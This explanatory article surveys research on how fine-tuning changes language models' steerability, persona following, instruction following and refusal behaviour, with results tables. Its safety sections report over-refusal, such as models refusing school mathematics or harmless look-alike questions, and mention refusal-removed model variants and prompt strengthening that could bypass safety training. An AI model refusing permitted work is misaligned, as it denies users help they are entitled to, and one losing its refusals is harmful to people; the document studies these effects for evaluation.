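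Some users need a model's answers to follow particular proportions. If an urn holds one red ball, two blue, four orange and six yellow, a model simulating random draws should answer "yellow" 46% of the time. A model that always answers "yellow" fails this task, even though yellow is the most likely colour. Simulating a national survey also requires matching proportions. Across seven test sets, the assistants' probabilities were further from the target proportions than the base models' in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn task.

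### Fine-tuning on tasks with many answers

Spectrum Tuning is itself a form of SFT. It works as follows:

1. Take one task, such as predicting a particular person's survey answers, and shuffle its examples.
2. Put a description of the task first in about 80% of the training sequences, and leave it out of the rest.
3. Add the examples one after another, each with its input, if it has one, and its output.
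4. Compute the usual loss on every output, but not on the description or inputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because nothing yet shows the model what kind of task it is.
5. Train a base model for a single pass through about 38,800 such sequences.

With z for the description and x and y for the inputs and outputs, the loss is

L = −[ log p(y₁ | z, x₁) + log p(y₂ | z, x₁, y₁, x₂) + … ]

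The model predicts the first output from only the description and the first input. If ten answers are equally common in the data, a model that gives each a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 2.3. A model that gives one answer 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each has an average loss of about 4.2. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the model to spread probability over all the answers that fit. On later outputs, the model can reduce its loss by using the earlier examples to narrow the range. Shuffling the examples removes any clue in their order, and training on the data only once gives the model less chance to memorise particular answers.

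The researchers tested Spectrum tuning on tasks from sources excluded from training. Compared with the base models, the Spectrum-tuned models had lower loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was about the same in ten of these comparisons, higher in three and lower in two. On free text, 28 of 33 comparisons were ties. The method mostly preserves the base model's steerability and improves the probabilities it assigns to multiple-choice answers.

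Spectrum Tuning does not produce a good assistant. Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit rules about form, compared with 81% for the released assistant. In a human evaluation, Spectrum-tuned models also often missed requirements such as "in five words".

### What this shows about the data and the loss

Spectrum Tuning uses the same token-level loss as ordinary SFT, so that loss function alone does not make a model less steerable. To find out what does, Sorensen and colleagues varied the data, the outputs included in the loss, and the starting model. In the table, prediction loss is for multiple-choice tasks and is scaled so that full Spectrum Tuning equals 1. The next column is the average distance from the target proportions, where lower is better.

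| Training | Prediction loss | Distance from target | Distinct valid answers, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.19 | 0.083 | 37.2 |
| Released assistant | 2.62 | 0.228 | 21.5 |
| Full Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 42.1 |
| Loss on the first output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 33.0 |
| 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite | 1.03 | 0.086 | 35.5 |
| 3,900 sequences of capability tasks | 1.03 | 0.111 | 21.2 |
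| Full Spectrum Tuning, starting from the assistant | 1.08 | 0.069 | 42.0 |

The two runs with 3,900 sequences differ only in their data. The capability tasks mostly have one correct answer, and training on them reduced variety to about the level of the released assistants. The gap in variety almost disappeared when the prompt also included a description, with 39.5 distinct answers against 40.8. Prediction loss was the same in both runs and far below the assistants'.

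Training on single-answer tasks can therefore reduce variety, but in this experiment it did not reproduce the assistants' poor predictions about people. The run was small, and its training sequences contained many solved examples, unlike most instruction data. The experiment does not show what a long run on ordinary instructions would do.

The last row matters to a team that has only an assistant model to start from. Spectrum Tuning removed most of the assistant models' excess loss, but it used 38,800 new sequences, so the models may have relearned the skill rather than recovered it.

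### Why steerability falls

Sorensen and colleagues offer three explanations for the original loss but test none of them directly. Instruction tuning may create priors too strong for a few examples to overcome. Developers may train too hard on tasks with a single correct answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. The researchers also suspect reinforcement learning, because it rewards the model for concentrating on the highest-scoring answer. They suggest comparing checkpoints from each training stage. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) compared OLMo-3 checkpoints and found them harder to steer after preference training, but it steered them by changing their internal representations rather than their prompts.

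In a later experiment that isolated SFT, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. The training response always took the same side. The researchers did this for both sides of six values and tested each checkpoint on new dilemmas, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training.

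Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt gave no preference. The developer may have wanted this, but the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, which they had done well before training. On multiple-choice questions where they failed to follow the instruction, they chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. Preference training and reinforcement learning had similar effects.

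This shows that one-sided SFT alone can reduce steerability. The result fits the idea of a strong prior, but the experiment tests explicit instructions rather than inference from a person's earlier answers. Ordinary instruction data is also rarely so one-sided.

Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value, without asking them to adopt it. On most questions where steering had failed, the models also failed to identify the correct answer. Fine-tuning only on recognition questions of this kind restored much of the steerability and left the models' default behavior mostly unchanged.

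The models may still have understood the values despite their failures on the recognition test. Training had taught them to pick one kind of option in a multiple-choice question, and the recognition test was also multiple choice. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still write an argument for it, although this ability also declined with more training. A test should therefore include written answers, because otherwise a habit tied to one format may look like a wider loss.

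### The pull back to the assistant

Persona prompts often ask for behaviour that conflicts with being helpful and knowledgeable. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old but answers "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron.

Their remedy strengthens the system prompt while the model writes. Before choosing each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate. The method computes these scores twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerates the difference:

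new score = persona score + α × (persona score − default score)

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next token could begin "1,538" or "really hot". With the persona prompt, "1,538" scores 2.0 and "really hot" scores 1.5. With the default prompt, they score 4.0 and 0.5. At α = 1, the new scores are 0 and 2.5. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "really hot" rises from 38% to 92%.

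In one test, models attempted school mathematics problems as a student who is bad at mathematics, and separately as one who is good at it. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved.

| Model | Weak student, α = 0 | Weak student, α = 1 | Weak student, α = 2 | Good student, α = 0 | Good student, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
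| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

Under ordinary prompting, the Qwen models barely changed their performance when playing the weak student, while Olmo changed a great deal, so assistants vary widely in how strongly they tend to answer competently. The good student's score dropped at α = 2, which shows that strong settings also damage the model's mathematics. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model plays a weak student convincingly, because a real one gets the easy problems right and makes recognisable mistakes.

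The side effects are clearer when the persona is a specialist who should decline unrelated questions. At α = 1, Llama's refusals of such questions rose from 18% to 61%, but its acceptance of questions within its specialty fell from 99% to 73%. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant, Llama still accepted 98% of questions in its specialty and refused 44% of the others. The method requires access to the model's logits and roughly doubles the computation.

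Dong and colleagues attribute the pull to post-training. Their experiments show that a stronger system prompt changes behaviour, but they tested only instruction-tuned models, so they have not shown that post-training is the cause. Testing the parent and the fine-tuned model with the same persona at several values of α would provide more direct evidence.

### From describing a persona to acting on it

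A model can sound like a character and still make choices the character would not make. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests those choices. For example, the model receives a long profile in which one detail is that the person is vegan, and then a request to order dinner that doesn't mention diet. A program checks whether everything in the basket is plant-based.

The benchmark has 2,460 tasks across questionnaires, chats, websites and desktop applications. In the chat version of the dinner task, a scripted assistant repeatedly tempts the persona with animal products, for example by suggesting salmon for just one night. Another task gives the model the profile of a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and rarely handles errors, along with a request for code that would normally include precautions such as error handling.

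Current models often succeed. Huang and colleagues tested 20 models, of which Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. But a model that passes a scenario in one setting may fail it in another. Huang and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios matched across all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of the scenarios in each setting but only 64% in all four, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 38% in all four. If Astra's failures had been unrelated across settings, it would have passed about 52% in all four, so some scenarios were harder for it than others across settings.

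Some failures in desktop applications come from trouble with the interface rather than with the persona. The benchmark also does not compare models before and after fine-tuning. A developer could do this by running both checkpoints with two profiles that differ only in the relevant trait, such as a vegan and a meat-eater, and counting how often the food order changes appropriately.

### Changing one feature of a style

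Style tests can measure how far a text moved in the requested direction separately from any unrequested changes. Chang and colleagues score each text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.4 in difficulty and no change in formality, and the model raises both by 0.3. The increase in difficulty is a quarter less than requested, a shortfall that Chang and colleagues call miscalibration. The unwanted change in formality is 0.3 out of a total movement of about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.71.

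In these tests, larger models got closer to the requested amount but still changed other features. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 in the 70B version, but the best side-effect score in the Llama family was 0.72. Reinforcement learning that rewarded hitting the target reduced the total error in a simpler test with two features, but side effects remained. These results come from released models and one reinforcement-learning run, so they don't measure losses caused by SFT. Repeating the measurements on checkpoints from before and after SFT could show, for instance, whether training on legal letters makes every rewrite more formal.

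### When a stable default is wanted

A consistent default is useful when the prompt says nothing about the user. Dierking and colleagues regard a narrow default as acceptable if context can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat to a stranger but should change it for someone who says they are vegan. Dong and colleagues likewise consider the helpful assistant persona appropriate for general chatbots and customer service.

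A model should keep some of its defaults even when a prompt asks it to change them. Spectrum-tuned models try to match any description, including a harmful one, and Sorensen and colleagues say the method needs further work on safeguards. Strengthening a system prompt could also help someone bypass a model's safety training. A higher steerability score is therefore an improvement only on requests the developer wants the model to follow.

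The table illustrates what should change with the context in four persona tests, and what should not:

| Context | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is six years old | Vocabulary and detail | The facts |
| The user is vegan | The recipe | Warnings about allergens |
| The model plays a weak student for a trainee teacher | The quality of the student's answers | Honest feedback when the teacher ends the exercise |
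| The user supplies five of their own emails | Tone, length and greeting | The date and price in the new email |

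## Testing whether the model keeps instructions and limits outside its trained task

A fine-tuned model still has to follow ordinary instructions unrelated to its trained task and notice when a request doesn't belong to that task. Testing the trained skill and instruction-following separately can miss failures, because many real requests need both at once. A combined test adds a second requirement to a query that tests the trained skill, such as using a particular format, replying in the user's language, or recognizing that the input is out of place.

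### A right answer in the wrong form

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a combined test of mathematics and instruction following. Its 420 problems range from primary-school sums to competition questions. Each comes with one to three added rules that a program can check, which might ban commas, require lowercase or specify the closing sentence. The hard score counts a response only if it follows every rule, and the program checks the mathematics separately.

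In one problem, Tang and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter assistant and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, and to write the whole response in lowercase. The original assistant kept to lowercase but made an arithmetic slip and answered −8x + 3. The fine-tuned model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but capitalized its sentences and called the remainder R.

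Across eight pairs of parent and fine-tuned models, mathematics SFT raised correctness on MathIF from 40.6% to 65.0% but lowered the hard score, the share of responses that followed every instruction, from 50.1% to 21.3%. The share of responses that were both correct and fully compliant fell from 21.1% to 15.1%.

A test that scores the task and the instruction together can also show a net gain, even when models follow the instruction less often. Tang and colleagues added the sentence "Use exactly three lines of comments in your code" to a set of programming problems. After coding SFT, the rate at which models obeyed this instruction fell from 31.5% to 19.1%, but the rate at which they both obeyed it and solved the problem rose from 6.4% to 15.2%, because they had rarely solved the problems before fine-tuning.

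It also helps to run the same problems without the added rules, because the rules can interfere with the skill. In Fu and colleagues' study, one small reasoning model solved 52.9% of the problems without the rules and 31.7% with them.

### What narrow fine-tuning cost

Tang and colleagues also tested the trained skills and the general abilities separately. The table gives averages over eight pairs of mathematics models, eight of coding models and three of nutrition models. All figures are percentages except the nutrition error, which averages the errors for carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy.

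| Models | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics | Explicit rules about form (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | Word for "answer" in the requested language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | Programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| Coding | Explicit rules about form (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | Conversational question answering | 95.9 | 62.2 |
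| Nutrition | Error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Nutrition | Reply in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognising input that is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

General SFT usually improves a model's ability to follow instructions. All the parent models had already been through instruction training, and narrow SFT removed some of that improvement.

The nutrition models show how this can happen even when the prompt contains the right instructions. Tang and colleagues trained and tested them using a prompt with instructions to reply in the language of the meal description, and to identify input unrelated to food and give zeros for it. But all 40,000 training inputs were meal descriptions in English, so the models could ignore both instructions without raising their training loss.

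The scores for language and for non-food input are rough. The scoring program searched for "contribute about" or "contributes about", which the prompt had suggested as wording for explaining an estimate. If a model invented a carbohydrate value for a non-food request but phrased it differently, the program would count the reply as recognising the problem. This could inflate the scores of the parent models, which were not trained on the phrase. A stricter test would check that all four numbers are zero and run a language detector on the reply.

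Other developers made the mathematics and coding models, but Fu and colleagues ran SFT themselves on four Qwen models, using about 18,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. For the general 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, while the hard score on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. The hard score also fell in the other three models, but they started at 10% or below, so their scores could not drop far. For the general 1.5-billion-parameter model, the drop amounted to nine of 420 prompts.

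Long reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues found that in three models, responses with longer reasoning followed fewer of the rules. When they repeated the rules after the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's hard score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This fits their suggestion that a model is less likely to follow a rule when thousands of tokens separate the rule from the answer.

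SFT on short factual answers can also weaken instruction-following. Shi and colleagues compared 60 fine-tuned checkpoints with their parents and found that the more a model's typical response had shortened, the more its IFEval score tended to fall (a rank correlation of 0.77). They conclude that models tend to fail when their responses depart from the parent's usual ones, most often by becoming shorter. The correlation doesn't prove that length causes the failures, but response length is easy to record, and a large change is a good reason to test instruction-following more closely.

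### Letting the parent write the final answer

Tang and colleagues' repair, SFT-as-context, leaves the weights of both models alone:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the query.
2. The parent receives the original query, the fine-tuned model's response without its reasoning, and an instruction to keep that response unless it contains a specific error.
3. The parent writes the final answer.

For mathematics and coding, the prompt instructs the parent to correct both errors and violations of the user's explicit requirements, and it repeats the query at the end. Without the repeated query, the hard score on MathIF fell from 45.8% to 36.1%, while correctness barely changed.

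To measure the repair, Tang and colleagues define a recovery rate, which is the share of the gap between the two models that the repair closes:

recovery rate = (score after repair − worse model's score) / (better model's score − worse model's score)

On IFEval, the mathematics models' parents scored 71.3, the fine-tuned models 52.7 and the repaired system 69.8. The recovery rate is (69.8 − 52.7) / (71.3 − 52.7), or about 92%. The formula also applies to the trained skill, where the parent is the worse model. On competition mathematics, the parents scored 11.3, the fine-tuned models 56.0 and the repaired system 53.8, which gives (53.8 − 11.3) / (56.0 − 11.3), or about 95%.

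On average, the repair closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. The nutrition system recognised 98.0% of non-food inputs and replied in the user's language 73.7% of the time. Its error on English meals was 18.4.

A high recovery rate only means that the repaired system comes close to the better of two models, which may be poor. The rate also becomes unstable when the two models score almost the same, because the denominator is close to zero. Joint success is more informative for a developer who needs both conditions met. The table compares the repaired system with an ideal selector, which always picks the better of the two models' responses.

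| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Ideal selector | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with rules | 21.1% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 30.7% |
| Code with three comment lines | 6.4% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 20.7% |

The repair did better than perfect selection on both tests, so the parent must sometimes have given a correct solution in the required form when neither model had done so. On MathIF, more than two thirds of the responses were still incorrect or broke a rule, despite recovery rates of 96% for correctness and 85% for the rules.

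An extra round of answering does not explain the improvement. When Tang and colleagues gave the parent models for the nutrition task their own first response as context, the error on English meals stayed high, at 36.6. When they gave the fine-tuned models their own response, recognition of non-food input stayed low, at 17.9%. Averaging the two models' token probabilities did not work well either, partly because the fine-tuned model gave the English word "contributes" such a high probability that the word was often still chosen after averaging.

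On MathIF, the fine-tuned models wrote 6,833 tokens per response on average, and the parents added 342 in a second pass, about 5% more. The addition was at most 13% on any mathematics or coding test. For English meals, the fine-tuned models wrote 415 tokens and the parents added 823, which tripled the total. The operator also has to keep both models running, and the parent can't start until the fine-tuned model has finished.

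The most common remaining failure on MathIF came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter parent, which often returned only the final number. One query asked how many players two baseball teams had between them and required the word "number" in the response. The system correctly answered 33 but left out the word. On the hard score, the 7-billion-parameter systems finished 7.5 points below their parents, and the 32-billion-parameter systems finished 1.8 points below theirs.

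A more serious failure appeared when the first model gave harmful answers. Tang and colleagues paired each of seven assistants with a public version edited to remove its refusals. The original assistants complied with 17.4% of harmful requests on average, and the edited versions with 71.1%. When the prompt included the edited version's response, the original assistants complied with 62.3%, a recovery rate of only 16%. Their instructions were to keep an answer that met the request, and did not cover whether the request was acceptable. The edit was not SFT, but a model that has stopped refusing because of SFT could cause the same problem.

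### Refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Safety SFT trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model is refusing the right requests, so tests use contrast sets, which pair each request the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer.

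Later tests follow the design of *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe counterparts made with as few changes as possible, such as how to kill a person. The unsafe questions are necessary because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

XSTest, an over-refusal test, is now too easy to separate leading commercial models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six of them on ten public suites and found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated. Jordan also logged blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model, which matters to anyone testing a model through a commercial service. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that model rankings on XSTest agree poorly with those on a newer over-refusal test, so a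 good XSTest score is weak evidence that a model handles other harmless requests well.

XSTest can still expose damage from a particular training run that other safety tests miss. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three broader safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions also rose, from 2% to 74%.

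### Why the refusals spread

Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless language, and SFT can teach a model to refuse requests containing that language too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, showed this by rewriting harmful training requests to remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". Before safety SFT, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. Afterwards it refused 71.4%, even though training had included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers. When further rewriting made the requests less like the originals, refusals dropped to 45.4%.

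The choice of harmless training examples made a large difference. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca with 248 examples based on the rewritten requests. The percentages below are for the same Llama 3 model.

| Outcome | Before safety SFT | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses school mathematics | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refuses ordinary chat requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
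| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal but made the model slightly less safe, and it still refused more than half of the difficult harmless requests. The near-total refusal of school mathematics is an extreme case. The model came from a version that others had altered to refuse very little, and a similar Qwen model refused only 30.4% of the mathematics after training with the general examples. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a reply that apologised and then helped could count as a refusal.

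The wording of responses to harmful requests in the training data can also affect how many safe requests a model answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. In one run, the responses to harmful requests opened with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explained the danger. In another, they contained only the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions after training with the stock refusal and 71% after training without it. Average scores on six standard benchmarks differed by less than a point, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

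Leaving out the refusal raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 6% on one test but left it at 2% on another.

To test what the model had linked to the refusal, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to training responses where the harmful request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as those about shooting photographs, compared with 88% when no training response had the sentence. They repeated this with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal", and compliance on harmless questions containing each word was lowest in the run that targeted that word. Part of the effect comes from the fixed opening rather than its meaning. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, the model still answered only 44% of the safe questions, which resembles the format specialisation seen in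 narrow SFT.

### Scoring both sides

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in *SSP-Bench*. A useful score should therefore reward the difference between the two rates. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, uses such a score:

discrimination = refusal rate on requests to refuse − refusal rate on requests to answer

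A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A perfect model scores 1.

López-Ávila and colleagues' results show why it helps to test harmless requests alongside harmful ones. They tested models on pairs of political requests that shared a subject but differed in intent. After training on refusals, a model refused 91.9% of the harmful requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.59 (the difference between the two rates). Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful training requests reduced these rates to 87.7% and 4.2%, which raised the score to 0.84. A test with only harmful requests would have shown just a small drop in refusals. However, they trained on the harmless examples with a KL penalty that kept the model close to its parent, so the gain does not come from ordinary SFT alone. They also tested this on only one topic.

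Testers should check both rates after any SFT run, even one with no safety data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 runs on harmless data, including general instructions, school mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

These contrast sets change the request itself. Some limits depend instead on where the model is deployed, since a civics tutor and a campaign office may want different responses to the same words. A developer can test this by keeping the request fixed and changing the system prompt, as in this illustration:

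| System prompt | Request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Civics tutor that must not write campaign material | Write a post urging first-time voters to back a party | Decline, and offer to explain the party's policies |
| Writing assistant for that party's campaign office | Write a post urging first-time voters to back a party | Write the post |
| Civics tutor that must not write campaign material | Explain how parties appeal to first-time voters | Explain |

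If the model writes the post in both settings, it is not following the tutor's limit. If it declines in both, it has learned to refuse the request regardless of the setting. If it also declines to explain how parties appeal to voters, the refusal extends to the whole subject.

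## Finding out whether an ability is erased or suppressed

When a fine-tuned model fails a context test, the repair depends on whether the ability is still in its weights. A developer can investigate by trying four changes, starting with the cheapest, and repeating the failed test after each one:

1. Remove the chat template, or replace it with another layout, and keep the words the same.
2. Rephrase the prompt so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still requires the same ability.
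3. Change the model's attention while it runs, so that more of it goes to the supplied material.
4. Retrain the model briefly on some examples of the lost task and test it on others.

The first three changes don't alter the weights, so if the ability returns after one of them, the fine-tuned weights must still contain it. If it doesn't return, the developer may have tried the wrong change. Repeated failures make erasure more likely but don't prove it.

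| Change | If the ability returns | If it does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Template removed | SFT suppressed the ability, at least partly through the template | Something else may trigger the loss, such as the wording of the request |
| Prompt rephrased | SFT suppressed the ability on prompts like the training data | The new wording may still resemble the training data, or may be harder to understand |
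| Attention changed | The ability is in the weights, but a shift in attention may not have caused the loss | The change may have been too weak or affected the wrong part of the model |
| Brief retraining | The model kept the ability or quickly learned it again | Erasure is likely, though other training data might still bring the ability back |

The parent model also needs to be tested without the template. If removing the template improves the parent's score as much as the fine-tuned model's, the template doesn't explain the difference between them.

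### A sentence hidden in a long prompt

Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of a suppressed context-sensitive ability. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model about it. The test requires little skill at following instructions, so it is a fairly even way to compare base models with assistants. The researchers removed the line breaks around the hidden sentence to make it harder to spot, and gave each model 400 prompts, with 20 text lengths and 20 sentence positions at each length.

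The score is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the reply. If K is the set of keywords, then

recall = (number of words in K that appear in the reply) / (number of words in K)

The hidden sentence recommends eating a sandwich and sitting in Dolores Park on a sunny day. If the keywords are "eat", "sandwich", "sit", "Dolores", "Park", "sunny" and "day", the reply "Have a sandwich in Dolores Park" scores 3/7, or 43%. Because the score gives partial credit, a recall of 92% does not mean the model failed on 8% of the prompts.

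The table compares eight base models with the assistants their developers made from them. The context window is the longest text a model can take in. For these results, the researchers also supplied the opening words of each reply.

| Context window, in tokens | Base model | Assistant with template | Assistant without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Llama 2 7B) | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 4,000 (Llama 2 13B) | 98.9% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
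| 8,000 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 84.7% | 99.3% |
| 128,000 | 86.9% | 95.6% | 98.2% |

With the template, six of the eight assistants recalled 0.4 to 15 points less than their base models. Removing the template improved recall in all eight and recovered more than half of the loss in five of those six. Each assistant's weights are the same with and without the template, so SFT and any later training had suppressed the recovered part of the ability rather than erased it. Llama 2 13B still recalled 2.8 points less than its base model without the template, and this test can't show whether that remaining loss is due to erasure.

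Several of the differences are tiny. For Llama 2 7B, removing the template added 0.2 points, less than the variation between different wordings of the prompt. Supplying the start of the reply may also hide losses that users would see. Without it, the weakest assistant's recall fell from 84.7% to 72.0%, and Llama 2 7B's from 99.2% to 92.5%.

### Less attention to the user's text

To see what the template changes inside the model, Wang and colleagues measured attention as each assistant produced the first token of its answer. In a middle layer, they chose the attention head that attended most to the user's text. In every model, adding the template reduced the share of attention on the user's tokens and increased the share on the assistant's.

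The shift does not always cause a failure. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models showed it even on shorter prompts, where they found the hidden sentence perfectly. A developer who measures only attention could therefore report a loss that users would not notice.

The researchers then tried to reverse the shift with attention steering. In one head per layer, they multiplied the attention on everything except the user's tokens by a factor α between 0 and 1, then rescaled the weights to add up to one:

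new weight on a user token = old weight / Z

new weight on any other token = α × old weight / Z

Here Z is the sum of the weights before rescaling. If 60% of the attention is on the user's text and α is 0.5, Z is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the user's share rises to 75%.

The steering experiments used two Llama 2 assistants. The QuAC benchmark consists of questions about a passage, and DROP also requires steps such as adding or counting. The score on both is the percentage of replies that contain the right answer.

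| Test | Assistant | With template | With template and steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | Llama 2 7B | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Hidden sentence | Llama 2 13B | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| QuAC | Llama 2 7B | 22.2 | 22.2 | not reported |
| QuAC | Llama 2 13B | 18.6 | 19.0 | not reported |
| DROP | Llama 2 7B | 44.2 | 44.2 | not reported |
| DROP | Llama 2 13B | 46.2 | 45.8 | not reported |

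For the 13-billion-parameter model, removing the template recovered 3.7 points and steering recovered 1.7. The figure for steering may be an overestimate, because the researchers tried six values of α and kept the one that did best on this same test. DROP scores were only 0.06 and 0.36 points lower with steering, but the researchers interpret this as a sign that steering interferes with more complex reasoning.

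Attention may therefore explain part of the suppression, but the evidence is weak. Choosing α on one set of prompts and measuring recall on another would make the test stronger. So would steering randomly chosen heads for comparison, much as Pandere and colleagues disabled random heads in their study of reweighted attention under knowledge conflict.

### Which task the model infers

A template is only one of the cues that can trigger a trained habit. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had already proposed a more general account. A model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it should do, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the trained tasks. If t is a possible task, the probability of a response is

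p(y | x, c) = Σ p(t | x, c) × p(y | x, c, t)

where the sum covers all the tasks the model might infer. The factor p(t | x, c) is the probability of inferring task t, and p(y | x, c, t) is the probability of the response once the model has inferred it. Fine-tuning can lower a score through either factor, as these invented numbers show:

| Model | Infers the right task | Succeeds at the task once inferred | Overall success |
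|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned, ability suppressed | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned, ability mostly erased | 90% | 18% | 16% |

Both fine-tuned models score 16%. If a new prompt raises the chance of inferring the right task back to 90%, the first model's score returns to 72%, while the second's stays at 16%.

Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages to make them less like the mostly English fine-tuning data, and this recovered in-context learning that instruction tuning had suppressed. But the method can miss a suppressed ability, because a model may do worse in another language for unrelated reasons. The parent model's score on the translated prompts shows how much of a failure comes from the translation. *HyperRepair* (2026) groups the task-inference account with later explanations in which the model keeps its knowledge but no longer accesses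 or applies it in the same way.

*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) measured how training on a series of new tasks affected a Llama 2 assistant's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The score fell by 34.7 points with worked examples in the prompt but only 8.9 points without them. If training had simply erased the ability to choose continuations, the two losses should have been more alike. The paper also found that forgetting correlated strongly with changes in the model's function vectors, which are patterns of activations that represent the task the model has inferred. It concludes that new tasks overshadow the old one instead of overwriting it.

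The account also fits the narrowly tuned model that answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" and kept its trivia ability under the two-stage remedy.

### Putting old weights back

When changes to the prompt and attention fail to restore the ability, a developer can copy some of the parent's weights into the fine-tuned model. If the ability returns, the copied weights may have supplied it. The result therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of suppression, but it does help locate the damage.

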